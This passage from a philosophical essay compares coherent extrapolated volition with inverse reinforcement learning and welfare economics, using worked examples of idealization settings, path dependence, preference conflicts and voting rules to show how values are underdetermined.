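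The procedure here weakens Fred's hatred and keeps his wish to be rid of it, although both are his. Most people will approve, but a procedure that always favors a person's wish to change a feeling over the feeling itself can give worse results. It would make a man crueller if his upbringing had taught him that compassion is weakness and he wished he felt less of it. Arbital acknowledges that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a self should control the others.

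The third clause can't be applied before the first two, because nobody can work out which definition of wisdom a wiser Fred would choose without already having a definition of wisdom. Yudkowsky's solution is to ask which definition Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster (the first two clauses), use that definition for the next round, and repeat until the answer stops changing.

The fourth clause assumes that the person develops among other people. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell, since people learn some of their kindness from growing up with others. Other people can also make someone worse, so he expects the procedure to leave out some social influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television. Someone has to decide which influences count as growing up, and that choice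 can greatly change the result. For example, a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult, because that idea comes from genes and parents. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI extrapolating the infant's volition alone might produce a kind of super-infant.

A programmer also has to decide who belongs to the "we" that grows up together. Arbital proposes everyone now alive, as a simple boundary that people could agree on. A commenter on the article lists several alternatives, including everyone who has ever lived, the people who would have existed in future generations, and a weighting by people's present influence. The commenter thinks none of them is the obvious choice.

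None of the four clauses includes a stopping point.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how an extrapolation can go wrong. One is spread, which is unpredictability in the result. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can foresee, your volition has some spread. Another is muddle, which is self-contradiction. You would be muddled about the banana if you would reject it once you had it but complain if you didn't get it.

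Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation, as with Fred's preference for box B. At a medium distance, the result would seem obvious only after long education and argument. Yudkowsky puts Fred's decision about Steve in this category. At a long distance, your present self would find the result blankly incomprehensible.

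These measures apply to a procedure already chosen. Spread is the variation in *v* that remains when θ is fixed. Two programmers who plan Fred's education differently could each get a result with no spread, yet the two results could contradict each other.

Yudkowsky also uses spread and distance to limit what an AI may do. He argues that they should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". He imagines an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. This may be a poor reason for an AI to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

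Yudkowsky asks for more agreement before an AI brings something about than before it prevents something, because a prohibition usually closes off less than a command. If there are 1,000 possible futures, forbidding one leaves 999, and people can still change course later. Steering towards a single future gives up the other 999. When spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

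This rule lets an AI act on an extrapolation that is only partly settled. Different versions of Fred may agree on little except that nobody should cover the solar system with paperclips, and that is enough for the AI to prevent it. But the line between the two kinds of instruction is not always clear. Protecting cheesecakes means interfering with anyone who wants to get rid of them, and the number of futures depends on how one divides them. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky also came to worry that requiring so much agreement would make the programmers' first design too hard to revise, and he decided that the rule might not belong in that design.

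### Choosing the conditions

Two extrapolations of the same person can differ because the programmers chose different conditions, because they applied the same conditions in a different order, or because the person has a conflict that no amount of information resolves.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper that argues against aligning AI to aggregated human preferences, point out that even the first two clauses, "if we knew more, thought faster", presuppose accuracy and competence. Someone who acquires many new false beliefs doesn't know more, and someone who uses extra time to rationalize hasn't improved their thinking. Anyone who extrapolates a volition must therefore already have standards for belief and reasoning. They add that we can apply such standards today, for example by scoring forecasts against events or judging a medical recommendation by how patients fare.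 They propose training AI to meet these standards directly, along with honesty and lawfulness, and leaving most other differences in values to the people who hold them.

They are right that the clauses are not neutral, and their standards exclude some settings, such as a course of flattering lies. But a standard of accuracy separates truths from falsehoods without determining which truths Fred should learn, or when. Standards of competence have a similar limit, as Kazeev and Phan acknowledge. One can score educational advice by the student's later earnings, by their autonomy, or by its effect on civic cohesion, and where people dispute the goal, choosing the score means choosing between values.

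The difference between reading about something and experiencing it also matters. *Too many cooks* (Horne 2022), a paper on idealized desires, describes someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit but would love it if he tried it. Most philosophers who base value on idealized desires would say he has some reason to try one. Suppose the same person has never taken heroin but would crave it if he did. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a blog post that compares CEV with philosophical theories of an ideal adviser, Yudkowsky notes that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think taking it was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him any.

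In both cases, the person doesn't want the thing now, would want it after trying it, and need not be wrong about any fact at that point. A procedure that only adds experience will recommend both. Yudkowsky suggests using a person's present values to judge the predicted experience, including the experience of having new desires fulfilled, without adopting those desires at full strength. This handles the heroin case, but it also gives more authority to the person's initial values, including any narrow ones that experience would have broadened. He grants that the suggestion moves the difficulty elsewhere in the problem without removing it.

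The amount of added capacity is harder to choose, because a person may be unable to check the result. A human brain could not hold everything a powerful AI knows, so a fully informed Fred would be an enormous mind with concepts that today's Fred lacks. Suppose this mind asks for a future that Fred finds meaningless, and can't explain its appeal to him. It may have recognized something valuable that he is too limited to understand, or the upgrades may have replaced his values with others. We can't test its answer as we would a weather forecast, because if a thing is valuable for Fred because his idealized self would value it, there is no separate fact to check the answer against. We would already have to know whether this mind is the right idealized self.

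Fred could refuse to follow any version of himself that he doesn't understand, but this would also block real improvements. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. A procedure that extrapolated only as far as they would readily agree would have kept that reaction. Yudkowsky would consider handing the world to a volition he can't understand, as long as he understands the reason for doing so. In less extreme cases, someone still has to choose how far to extrapolate.

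### The order of the steps

An extrapolation is path-dependent if the final values depend on the order in which information or experience is added. A reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem reaches the same probabilities whichever of two clues comes first, so if Fred's guess about the diamond depended on the order of the clues, we could call that an error. No comparable rule exists for changes in what a person cares about.

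Suppose Fred's concern for wild animals is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and he supports a ban on hunting if that number is above 0.5. A year of nursing injured animals would move his concern halfway towards 1, and a year of living with hunters would move it halfway towards 0.

| Order | Start | After the first year | After the second year | Supports the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, then hunters | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | No |
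| Hunters, then animals | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | Yes |

Both versions of Fred have had the same two experiences and can know the same facts. Giving him more time doesn't settle his verdict. If he keeps alternating between the two experiences, his starting point gradually stops mattering, but his concern swings between 1/3 and 2/3, so his verdict depends on the year in which the programmer stops. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.5, where he began, but the decision to average would be one more setting for the programmer to choose.

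Real people don't change by fixed fractions, and nobody has measured how much of this effect would remain in someone with far more knowledge and time. An idealized Fred might notice that the last year always has the most influence on him, and try to correct for it. To do that, he would need a view about how much influence each year should have.

The comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* discuss a related problem that the philosopher David Sobel raised for ideal adviser theories. If an adviser must live two lives to compare them properly, one has to come first, and it will have shaped the adviser before the second begins.

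### Conflicts that information does not resolve

A person's preferences can conflict even when she has all the facts. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. She would still have to give up one of these comparisons after learning everything about the toppings and her own circular preferences. Arbital suggests that a helper could offer all three toppings at once and see which she takes, measure which she enjoys most, let her choose for herself, or work out what she would ask for after learning about preference reversals. If that last answer depends on how someone explains preference reversals to her, the helper can go back to one of the other methods. All four methods are reasonable, but they may lead to different choices of topping.

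It is less clear that anyone could compare whole lives. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 against accounts on which a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, sets out two arguments. The first is about a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to grasp how this makes the friends feel. If the person has no empathy herself, she may have no reason to care what the empathetic adviser wants.

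The second argument is that the adviser may be impossible. A person can choose between liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person, but not between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity, because each choice develops or destroys the capacities needed to appreciate the other life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change its personality to suit each life, and would then have no stable personality from which to prefer one.

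Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments target accounts that define full information as everything there is to know about a person's options. If full information means only what the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. This narrower definition would keep the adviser recognizably the same person but leave her blind to any life she lacks the capacity to appreciate. The choice between these two meanings of "knew more" is one of the settings in θ.

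Horne argues that the answer remains open whether or not Rosati is right about the adviser. His example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation, rich experiences and close relationships, and strongly wants to protect the environment. Information can remove some wishes, such as a person's wish to drink from a glass once he learns it holds petrol and not gin, but it also reveals new options. Greenie could do equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investment banker in green technology. Horne adds that she might also find purpose, friendship and intellectual challenge as a violent eco-terrorist.

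A single ideal Greenie may be able to understand all these lives and find them equally attractive. She then gives the actual Greenie equally strong reasons to become a biologist, a banker and a terrorist, and no way to choose among them. Or perhaps no single mind can hold all these outlooks, and there are several ideal Greenies with conflicting advice. The terrorist despises the conservationist for achieving so little in such comfort, and the conservationist is horrified by the terrorist's violence. All of them developed from the same actual desires, so those desires don't determine whose advice to follow.

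The terrorist is the weakest part of the example, because Horne has to suppose that Greenie would be happy in that life. Most people who care about the environment also care about not killing anyone, and more information would hardly weaken that concern. But the argument still works with only the respectable careers. Some people will see no harm in a tie between good lives, but Horne thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing a breakfast cereal, not for choosing a life. He would let the actual Greenie decide which ideal self to listen to.

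He first considers whether anything else could break the tie. Scientists sometimes choose between theories by their elegance, and one could also choose between ideal selves that way. But if elegance is part of what makes a self ideal, every ideal self already has enough of it, and if it isn't, the tie-breaker is an outside value that Greenie may not share.

Another option is to choose the ideal self closest to the actual one. Horne asks how to measure closeness, since one could count the desires that survive, or weight them by their strength or by how long Greenie has had them. He also doubts that closeness should matter so much, since Greenie's present desires may rest on mistakes, which was the reason for idealizing her.

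The ideal selves could also vote, but then someone has to choose the voting rule. Suppose there are nine ideal Greenies, who rank three careers as follows.

| Number of ideal selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Banker | Biologist | Climate scientist |
| 3 | Climate scientist | Biologist | Banker |
| 2 | Biologist | Climate scientist | Banker |

Although all nine voters are fully informed, the result depends on the voting rule. If only first choices count, the banker wins with four votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, the biologist wins with 11 points to 8 for each of the others. The banker would even lose a head-to-head vote against either alternative. Horne mentions this known weakness of counting only first choices.

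### What would have to converge

A defender of extrapolation can reply that all these differences may shrink as people learn and think more. Perhaps any reasonable procedure would lead Fred to much the same values. Let Θ be the set of settings that count as reasonable. Full convergence means that *E*(*x*, θ) is the same for every θ in Θ.

Convergence would have to hold across different choices of information and capacity, and across different orders, stopping points and ways of settling conflicts. Convergence in one respect doesn't guarantee it in another. In the hunting example, versions of Fred with different starting attitudes end up in the same cycle, but stopping a year later reverses the verdict. CEV also needs agreement between people. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree on some proposition after extrapolation.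 That would show wide agreement under one procedure, but another might give a figure of 20 per cent with equal confidence.

Yudkowsky leaves open whether different starting definitions of volition would lead to the same final definition or to several, each stable and best by its own criterion. If there are several, he is content with any of them, as long as people end up in what he calls a "Nice Place to Live". This may be sensible, but it means giving up on convergence and relying on a judgement about which places are nice.

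A claim of convergence also means little until someone specifies Θ, the set of procedures being compared. Convergence is guaranteed if Θ contains only one procedure, and almost certainly fails if Θ includes brainwashing or Yudkowsky's potted plant. An informative claim needs a set between these extremes, and deciding which procedures are reasonable enough to include raises the same questions as choosing the idealization conditions.

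An extreme result can be a good reason to reconsider an idealization procedure. Arbital argues that if a procedure finds no agreement even on whether people want to avoid being killed by a paperclip-making AI, the programmers have probably picked a silly procedure and should think again. But if programmers keep discarding procedures until one produces agreement, that agreement is no longer good evidence that reasonable procedures converge. Arbital warns against making a dozen attempts, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3).

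Partial convergence is much more plausible. A verdict is robust if every θ in Θ produces it, and some verdicts may be robust even when the full sets of values differ. Greenie's ideal selves disagree about her career, but all of them would object to someone poisoning the oceans. Adding a procedure to Θ can remove robust verdicts but never create them, so agreement across more procedures will tend to cover fewer questions. Under Arbital's proposal, an AI would protect people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. However, the two versions of Fred disagree even about a hunting ban, which matters more than pizza toppings.

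## How a rationality assumption corresponds to an idealization procedure

To see how closely the choice of a rationality assumption matches the choice of idealization conditions, we can write both methods as functions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's equation describes how a planner turns a reward function into behaviour:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

For extrapolation, let *m* be a person's mental state and θ the settings of an idealization procedure *I*. The extrapolated values are

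$$V = I(m,\theta)$$

This resembles the earlier *E*(*x*, θ) = *v*, but *V* must be a complete reward function, with a number for every state and action, so that we can compare it with *R*. That is a strong demand, because a person who has reflected for fifty years might still be unable to put numbers on everything. The equation for π, and the theorem that any reward function fits any policy, come from Armstrong and Mindermann. The equation for *V*, the translations between the two and the numerical example are constructions for this comparison, not published results.

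A planner takes values and returns behaviour, whereas an idealization procedure takes a person and returns values. The counterpart of an idealization procedure is therefore an IRL method, which runs a planner backwards to infer values from behaviour. In the blog post *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong looks for a single algorithm of this form. It would take any human agent and return a reasonable reward function for them by examining their internal models and combining the preferences it finds there into a coherent whole.

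### From a planner to an idealized person

In one translation, the observer assumes a planner *p* and looks for a reward function *R* that solves *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the person's policy. This is ordinary IRL. The observer then imagines someone who has the same *R* and always follows the best policy for it, and treats them as the idealized version of the original person.

If the observer attributes Mia's coffee drinking to a craving, idealized Mia never drinks coffee. If the observer instead assumes that Mia always chooses what she likes best, idealized Mia does exactly what the real Mia does. In both cases, the planner serves as an idealization condition because it determines which errors to remove.

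Even for a fixed planner, several reward functions *R* often solve the equation. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 result that some predictions about behaviour in changed circumstances are the same for all these solutions. What the idealized person would do is also a question about changed circumstances, so it may have a single answer even where *R* is not uniquely determined. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that IRL generally can't identify the best policy for agents that don't discount later rewards at a constant rate.

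Idealized Mia is just Mia's reward function with a perfect planner attached. The real Mia did not become her through any process, such as being given information or time to think. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to a similar approach in economics, where researchers try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in an outer psychological shell, and that this model is problematic as both psychology and philosophy. In Mia's case, the inner agent would be *R* together with its best policy, and the shell would be the real Mia's planner.

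The equation doesn't require this picture, since *p* can be any function and need not describe a separate part of the mind. But someone who wants a machine to obey idealized Mia needs a reason to think that *R* belongs to Mia. Economists who work this way haven't agreed on one, and *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) notes that they have no explicit consensus on what the corrected preferences are supposed to be.

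### From an idealized person to a planner

The other translation starts with the idealization procedure. The programmer chooses θ, runs the procedure on the person's mental state, and takes the output *V* as the person's reward function. The matching planner is whatever turns *V* into the person's actual behaviour:

$$p_\theta\big(I(m,\theta)\big) = \pi$$

Every departure from the best policy for *V* now counts as an error, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> has to account for all of them.

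For a single false belief, such as Fred's about the diamond, one can approximate the procedure by asking the person what he would want if the belief turned out to be false. The matching planner is then easy to describe. Kazeev and Phan consider such questions a real improvement on collecting people's immediate reactions, but only a partial one, because existing convictions can still distort the answers.

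Suppose the procedure gives Fred the hunter-gatherer fifty years of education, and he ends up valuing mathematics above everything else. Since the real Fred has never done any mathematics, the translation counts his whole life of hunting as a failure to pursue it, and the matching planner must map valuing mathematics to tracking deer. Such a planner exists by Theorem 1, and the simplest one makes Fred track deer whatever he values.

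This translation always succeeds, so its success is not evidence about Fred or about the quality of the procedure. Even if a programmer decoded values from the waving leaves of Yudkowsky's potted plant, any such values would fit Fred's behaviour, given a suitable planner.

### A pastry today or a cake tomorrow

Nadia has a voucher for either a pastry on day 1 or a cake on day 2. The pastry is worth 6 units to her when she eats it, and the cake 10. When she compares options, she halves the value of anything she can't have immediately.

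On day 0 both treats are still to come, so she compares 3 with 5 and says she wants the cake. On day 1 the pastry is in front of her and counts in full, while the cake still counts half. She compares 6 with 5 and takes the pastry.

One explanation is that Nadia's impatience is a bias. Her reward function gives 6 to the pastry and 10 to the cake, with no penalty for waiting, but her planner discounts anything that isn't immediate. This does no harm on day 0, when it discounts both treats equally, but it causes a mistake on day 1.

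The other explanation is that her impatience is a value. Waiting is itself bad for her and halves the cake's value, so her reward function gives 6 to the pastry and 5 to the cake with the wait included. Her planner errs on day 0 by overlooking the extra day's wait for the cake. On day 1 she takes that wait fully into account and correctly chooses the pastry.

Each explanation has a matching idealization. If impatience is a bias, the programmer can idealize Nadia by asking her on day 0, when she is calm and neither treat is within reach, and accepting her answer. This gives 3 for the pastry and 5 for the cake, which are the same preferences as 6 and 10 in smaller units. If impatience is a value, the programmer can idealize her by having her vividly experience day 1, with the pastry in front of her and the wait ahead, and accepting the answer she gives then. This gives 6 for the pastry and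 5 for the cake.

| | Impatience is a bias | Impatience is a value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the pastry | 6 | 6 |
| Reward for the cake, including the wait | 10 | 5 |
| The planner's mistake | Halves the cake on day 1 | Overlooks the wait on day 0 |
| Matching idealization | A calm moment on day 0 | Vivid experience of day 1 |
| What idealized Nadia chooses | The cake | The pastry |
| What the real Nadia does | Asks for the cake, then takes the pastry | Asks for the cake, then takes the pastry |
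| Regret if she takes the pastry | 4 | 0 |
| Regret if a helper makes her wait | 0 | 1 |

Changing the treats won't show which explanation is right, because under both she starts waiting once the cake is worth more than 12. If the cake were worth 14, for example, she would wait under either explanation, because 7 is more than 6.

Offering Nadia a locked box for the pastry on day 0 also doesn't show whether her impatience is a bias or a value. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) model both naive agents, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, and sophisticated agents, who do and plan around it. A naive Nadia would see no use for the box, since she expects to wait anyway. A sophisticated Nadia would use it, because she would rather have the cake at 5 than the pastry at 3. Her choice shows whether she can predict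 her own behaviour, but using the box would prevent a mistake if her impatience is a bias and would be a mistake if it is a value.

One normative assumption Armstrong discusses in *Normative assumptions* is that people's stated regret is accurate. If Nadia says on day 2 that she wishes she had waited, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that her impatience was a bias. But by day 2 the wait would have been over, so her regret may leave out the burden of waiting, which is what the two explanations disagree about.

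The vivid-experience procedure also has no specified stopping point, and its answer depends on where it stops. If the programmer lets Nadia go on to live through day 2, with the cake on her plate, the cake is worth its full 10 and she ranks it above the pastry, so the procedure gives the same answer as the calm moment. It matches "impatience is a value" only if it stops on day 1.

A programmer could also leave Nadia as she is and accept her preferences on each day. She would then value the cake more on day 0 and the pastry more on day 1, without being mistaken on either day. The formalism allows this because rewards can depend on the state, and a state can include the date. But a helper deciding on day 0 whether to lock up the pastry would still have to choose which day's preferences to serve.

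### What would make a translation informative

Both of Nadia's planners resemble real human tendencies. People overrate what is in front of them, and they underestimate in advance how much waiting will bother them. A translation that produces either planner implies a psychological claim about her that could be wrong. The planner that makes Fred track deer whatever he values implies no such claim.

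One way to tell the difference is to keep the planner and change the values. If the cake were worth only 4 to Nadia, the planner that halves delayed rewards would have her ask for the pastry on day 0 too, since 3 is more than 2, which is how we would expect a person to respond. Fred's planner, however, would keep him tracking deer even if he hated it.

We can also ask whether one planner fits many people. Suppose the calm-moment procedure finds that Nadia and her brother both value the pastry at 6 and the cake at 10, but she takes the pastry and he waits. A planner returns only one policy for each reward function, so no single planner fits them both. Perhaps she multiplies the value of delayed things by 0.5 and he by 0.9. Anyone whose factor is above 0.6 will wait for the cake. A planner with one adjustable number can therefore cover a whole population, and that number describes a specific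 way in which people differ.

If CEV's extrapolation led everyone to exactly the same values, the translation would have to attribute every difference in how people act in the same situation to differences in their errors. Someone who thinks that Nadia and her brother simply care about different things would have to reject either the translation or the extrapolation procedure that made them agree.

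Evans and colleagues' model uses a restricted set of planners, which can have false beliefs and particular biases. It infers these together with the agent's preferences from the agent's movements around a simple grid. The researchers test the results against the explanations people give, assuming that people explain behavior well when the setting is simple and familiar. A small number of observed actions often fits more than one set of preferences, and the model then reproduces the range of explanations people offer. So a psychologically plausible planner can still leave several explanations possible, as it does with Nadia.

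Agreement with human judges also depends on the assumptions the judges share. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A planner that seems natural to one group may therefore seem contrived to another.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider another possible source of planners, the idea that many biases made good use of limited mental capacity in our ancestors' environments. If so, a theory of those environments could indicate which planners to expect in people. They think this would be extremely difficult, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. People who use contraception, for example, are not mistaken about how many descendants they want.

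Armstrong is more hopeful about assumptions made only for humans. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, he points out that his algorithm may return nonsense for non-human agents, so a programmer can build in assumptions about how humans work. He sees no reason in advance why the algorithm would have to be as complicated as the reward function it extracts. This would make a good planner easier to write down, but someone would still have to choose which assumptions to include.

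### Idealization without limits

Theorem 1 has a counterpart for idealization. If the procedure is unrestricted, then for any person and any values, some procedure starts with that person and returns those values. To prove this, let *I* return the chosen values whatever mental state it receives.

Drugs, brain surgery and indoctrination are real processes that can change an actual mind, so this need not be just a mathematical trick. Armstrong and Mindermann note that there is no theoretical limit on how successfully a machine could manipulate what people do, though their claim is about actions, not values. Still, if a machine could make someone act on new values in every situation, including when asked what she cares about, no behavioural test could show that she didn't hold them.

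So saying that some idealization of Nadia would value paperclips is as empty as saying that some planner makes a love of paperclips fit her behaviour. Both claims need limits on which procedures or planners count as reasonable. *The Specification Trap* (2025) considers giving an AI a procedure for constructing values instead of a list of values, and finds that one must still choose a procedure. Philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas have proposed procedures with radically different results, and behavioural data can't show which is correct. The paper attributes this to the gap between "is" and "ought", as Armstrong and Mindermann do for planners.

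Armstrong and Mindermann also use their equation to describe a person whose preferences a machine has altered. They add a switch to her state. When it is off, she behaves as usual, and when it is on, she follows the best policy for a new reward function the machine picked. As with Armstrong's button-pressing agent, her behaviour is consistent with either a change in her values or an override of the old ones. They also mention the stranger possibility that the switch destroys her rationality but happens to make her do exactly what her altered values require.

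We can think of an idealization procedure as such a switch. Suppose a course of education leads Nadia to always wait for the larger reward. We can't tell from her behaviour before and after the course whether the course improved her judgement, gave her new values or overrode her old ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding in terms of regret: a machine overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour scores poorly on that function. The course saves Nadia from a loss of 4 if her impatience was a bias, but if it was a value, the course causes her a loss of 1 and is to that extent an override. We therefore need a decomposition of the real Nadia before we can say whether the course idealized her.

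Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the definition has no natural zero point, so a machine that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. The definition also doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. By this standard, forcing Nadia to wait could score better than leaving her alone, but many people would object to forcing her for reasons unrelated to the score.

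### A proposal that makes both choices

A single system can contain both a rationality assumption and an idealization procedure. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, June Ku introduces MetaEthical.AI, a program written to run with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the human brains in it. For each brain, the program first looks for the decision algorithm it carries out. The algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure, summarize its behaviour briefly, and interpret the person charitably, as coherent and good at pursuing her ends. This last requirement is a rationality assumption, although the program applies it to the brain's workings as well as to behaviour.

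The program then simulates many ways the person's thinking could continue and combines the resulting values. It gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value. This is an idealization procedure, and the weights are among its settings.

The translation from planners to idealized people takes the reward function behind a person's present behaviour to be her extrapolated values. Ku's program separates the two. Its charitable interpretation identifies what the person prefers now, and the simulated continuations can still change those preferences. If Ku is right to separate them, we can identify the preferences that the idealization starts from by fixing a planner, but we still need to specify how those preferences may change to reach her extrapolated values.

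In the discussion beneath *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a reader asked how the program could recognize a distortion of someone's values, given that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. So if Nadia believes in deciding things calmly in advance, the program would tend towards the cake, and if she trusts what she feels when the thing is in front of her, it would tend towards the pastry. If she believes both, the program has to weigh one standard against the other.

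### Where the match ends

Rationality assumptions and idealization procedures correspond closely in the choices they leave open, but less closely in the evidence they use, because a mental state includes more than a policy. For instance, Armstrong and Mindermann describe two poker programs that make the same call in one hand, one to win money and the other to flatter an opponent. An idealization procedure can treat two such minds differently, but an observer who sees only the call and applies one fixed planner can't.

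Some features of extrapolation have no counterpart in IRL. Solving *p*(*R*) = π gives the same set of reward functions whatever order the observer watched the behaviour in, but Fred's values may depend on the order in which he learns things. He may also form new values along the way, which has no equivalent in IRL. Whether the two methods have the same underdetermination problem depends partly on how much these differences matter.

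| Inverse reinforcement learning | Extrapolated volition | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | Mental state *m* | Partial, since people with different mental states can have the same policy |
| Reward function *R* | Extrapolated values *V* | Close only if present values are also the final ones |
| Planner *p* | Everything the procedure corrects | Always available, but often uninformative |
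| Solving *p*(*R*) = π for *R* | Running *I*(*m*, θ) | Close |
| Choice of planner | Choice of idealization conditions θ | Close |
| Agent that follows the best policy for *R* | Idealized person | Close in behaviour, but only the idealized person has a history |
| Regret of the actual policy | What the person loses by the standard of *V* | Close |
| Any reward function fits any policy | An unlimited procedure can give anyone any values | Close |
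| Several reward functions fit one planner and policy | Spread in *V* when θ is fixed | Loose, since one comes from limited evidence and the other from chance events |
| New environments that narrow down *R* | **No counterpart** | The procedure already starts from the whole mental state |
| **No counterpart** | Order in which information or experience arrives | The order of observation doesn't change the solutions for *R* |
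| **No counterpart** | Values formed during the procedure | Standard IRL assumes a fixed *R* |
| **No counterpart** | Distance between the result and what the person can now understand | Regret measures lost value, not how hard a result is to explain |
| **No counterpart** | People growing up together, as in CEV | The basic model has one agent |

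## How economists decide which choices are mistakes

Welfare economists try to work out which policies make people better off. They infer people's preferences from their choices, as IRL does, and many then correct the result for error, as an idealization procedure does.

### Revealed preference and inconsistent choices

If a shopper takes blueberries when she could have had huckleberries, an economist who relies on revealed preference concludes that she is better off with blueberries. The method requires her choices to be consistent. If she picks blueberries over huckleberries from one menu, she must not pick huckleberries from another menu that also offers blueberries. As long as her choices pass such tests, the economist can rank all the options and use the ranking to decide on her behalf.

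Real choices often fail the tests. Infante and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug, and could then sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money on the same terms. Already owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

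Rules of consistency don't identify which choices are mistakes either. In a well-known puzzle, people first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Many take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination. But a person could restore consistency by changing either choice, and the theory doesn't determine which one to change.

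Some people do want to follow such rules. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then let them reconsider lottery choices that broke those rules. Many revised their choices, which is good evidence that they saw the inconsistency as a mistake. But an outsider couldn't necessarily tell from the same rules which choice to correct.

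### A ranking that never overrules a choice

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines a person's welfare by their choices, without asking what they really want. It ranks two options only when the person's choices between them don't conflict.

They describe each choice situation by a menu *X* and an ancillary condition *d*. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner should ignore, such as which option is the default. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options a person is willing to choose in that situation, and let *G* be the set of situations that the economist accepts as evidence about her welfare. Then *x* ranks above *y*, written *x* *P*\* *y*, if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available:

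$$x\,P^{*}\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d)\in G \text{ with } x,y\in X$$

If she picks *y* from a menu in even one accepted situation, nothing else on that menu ranks above *y* under *P*\*. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this property orders only some of the pairs that *P*\* orders.

They also prove that *P*\* has no cycles. Suppose *a* ranked above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. Offered all three, she could not choose *b* because *a* is available, *c* because *b* is available, or *a* because *c* is available. That would leave her nothing to choose, which contradicts the assumption that she is willing to choose something from every menu.

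The drawback is that *P*\* may leave many pairs unranked. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who prefers strawberry jam to any other single flavour and to going without, but who takes nothing when faced with thirty flavours. *P*\* does not rank strawberry against taking nothing. One could argue that taking nothing is best for him because he chose it from the full range, or that strawberry is best because he chooses it whenever the decision is manageable.

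Economists must also decide which features of a situation are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner made the choice instead. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so its colour is part of the option. The moment when a person chooses does not carry over to the planner's choice, so Bernheim and Rangel treat it as ancillary. They acknowledge that other economists may classify features differently. However, if every feature of a situation counted as part of the option, each option would appear in only one situation, and past choices would give a planner no guidance.

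### Deleting suspect choices

An economist who wants a more complete ranking can remove situations from *G*. Suppose Ruth makes seven dessert choices in a canteen.

| Choice | Menu | Presentation | What Ruth takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cake, fruit | Cake in front | Cake |
| 2 | Cake, fruit | Fruit in front | Fruit |
| 3 | Cake, yoghurt | Side by side | Cake |
| 4 | Fruit, yoghurt | Side by side | Fruit |
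| 5 | Cake, fruit, yoghurt | Cake in front | Cake |
| 6 | Cake, fruit, yoghurt | Fruit in front | Fruit |
| 7 | Cake, fruit, yoghurt | Yoghurt labelled as ice cream | Yoghurt |

If all seven choices count, *P*\* ranks no dessert above another, because Ruth has chosen each dessert at least once when each of the others was available. Any ranking therefore depends on which choices the economist deletes.

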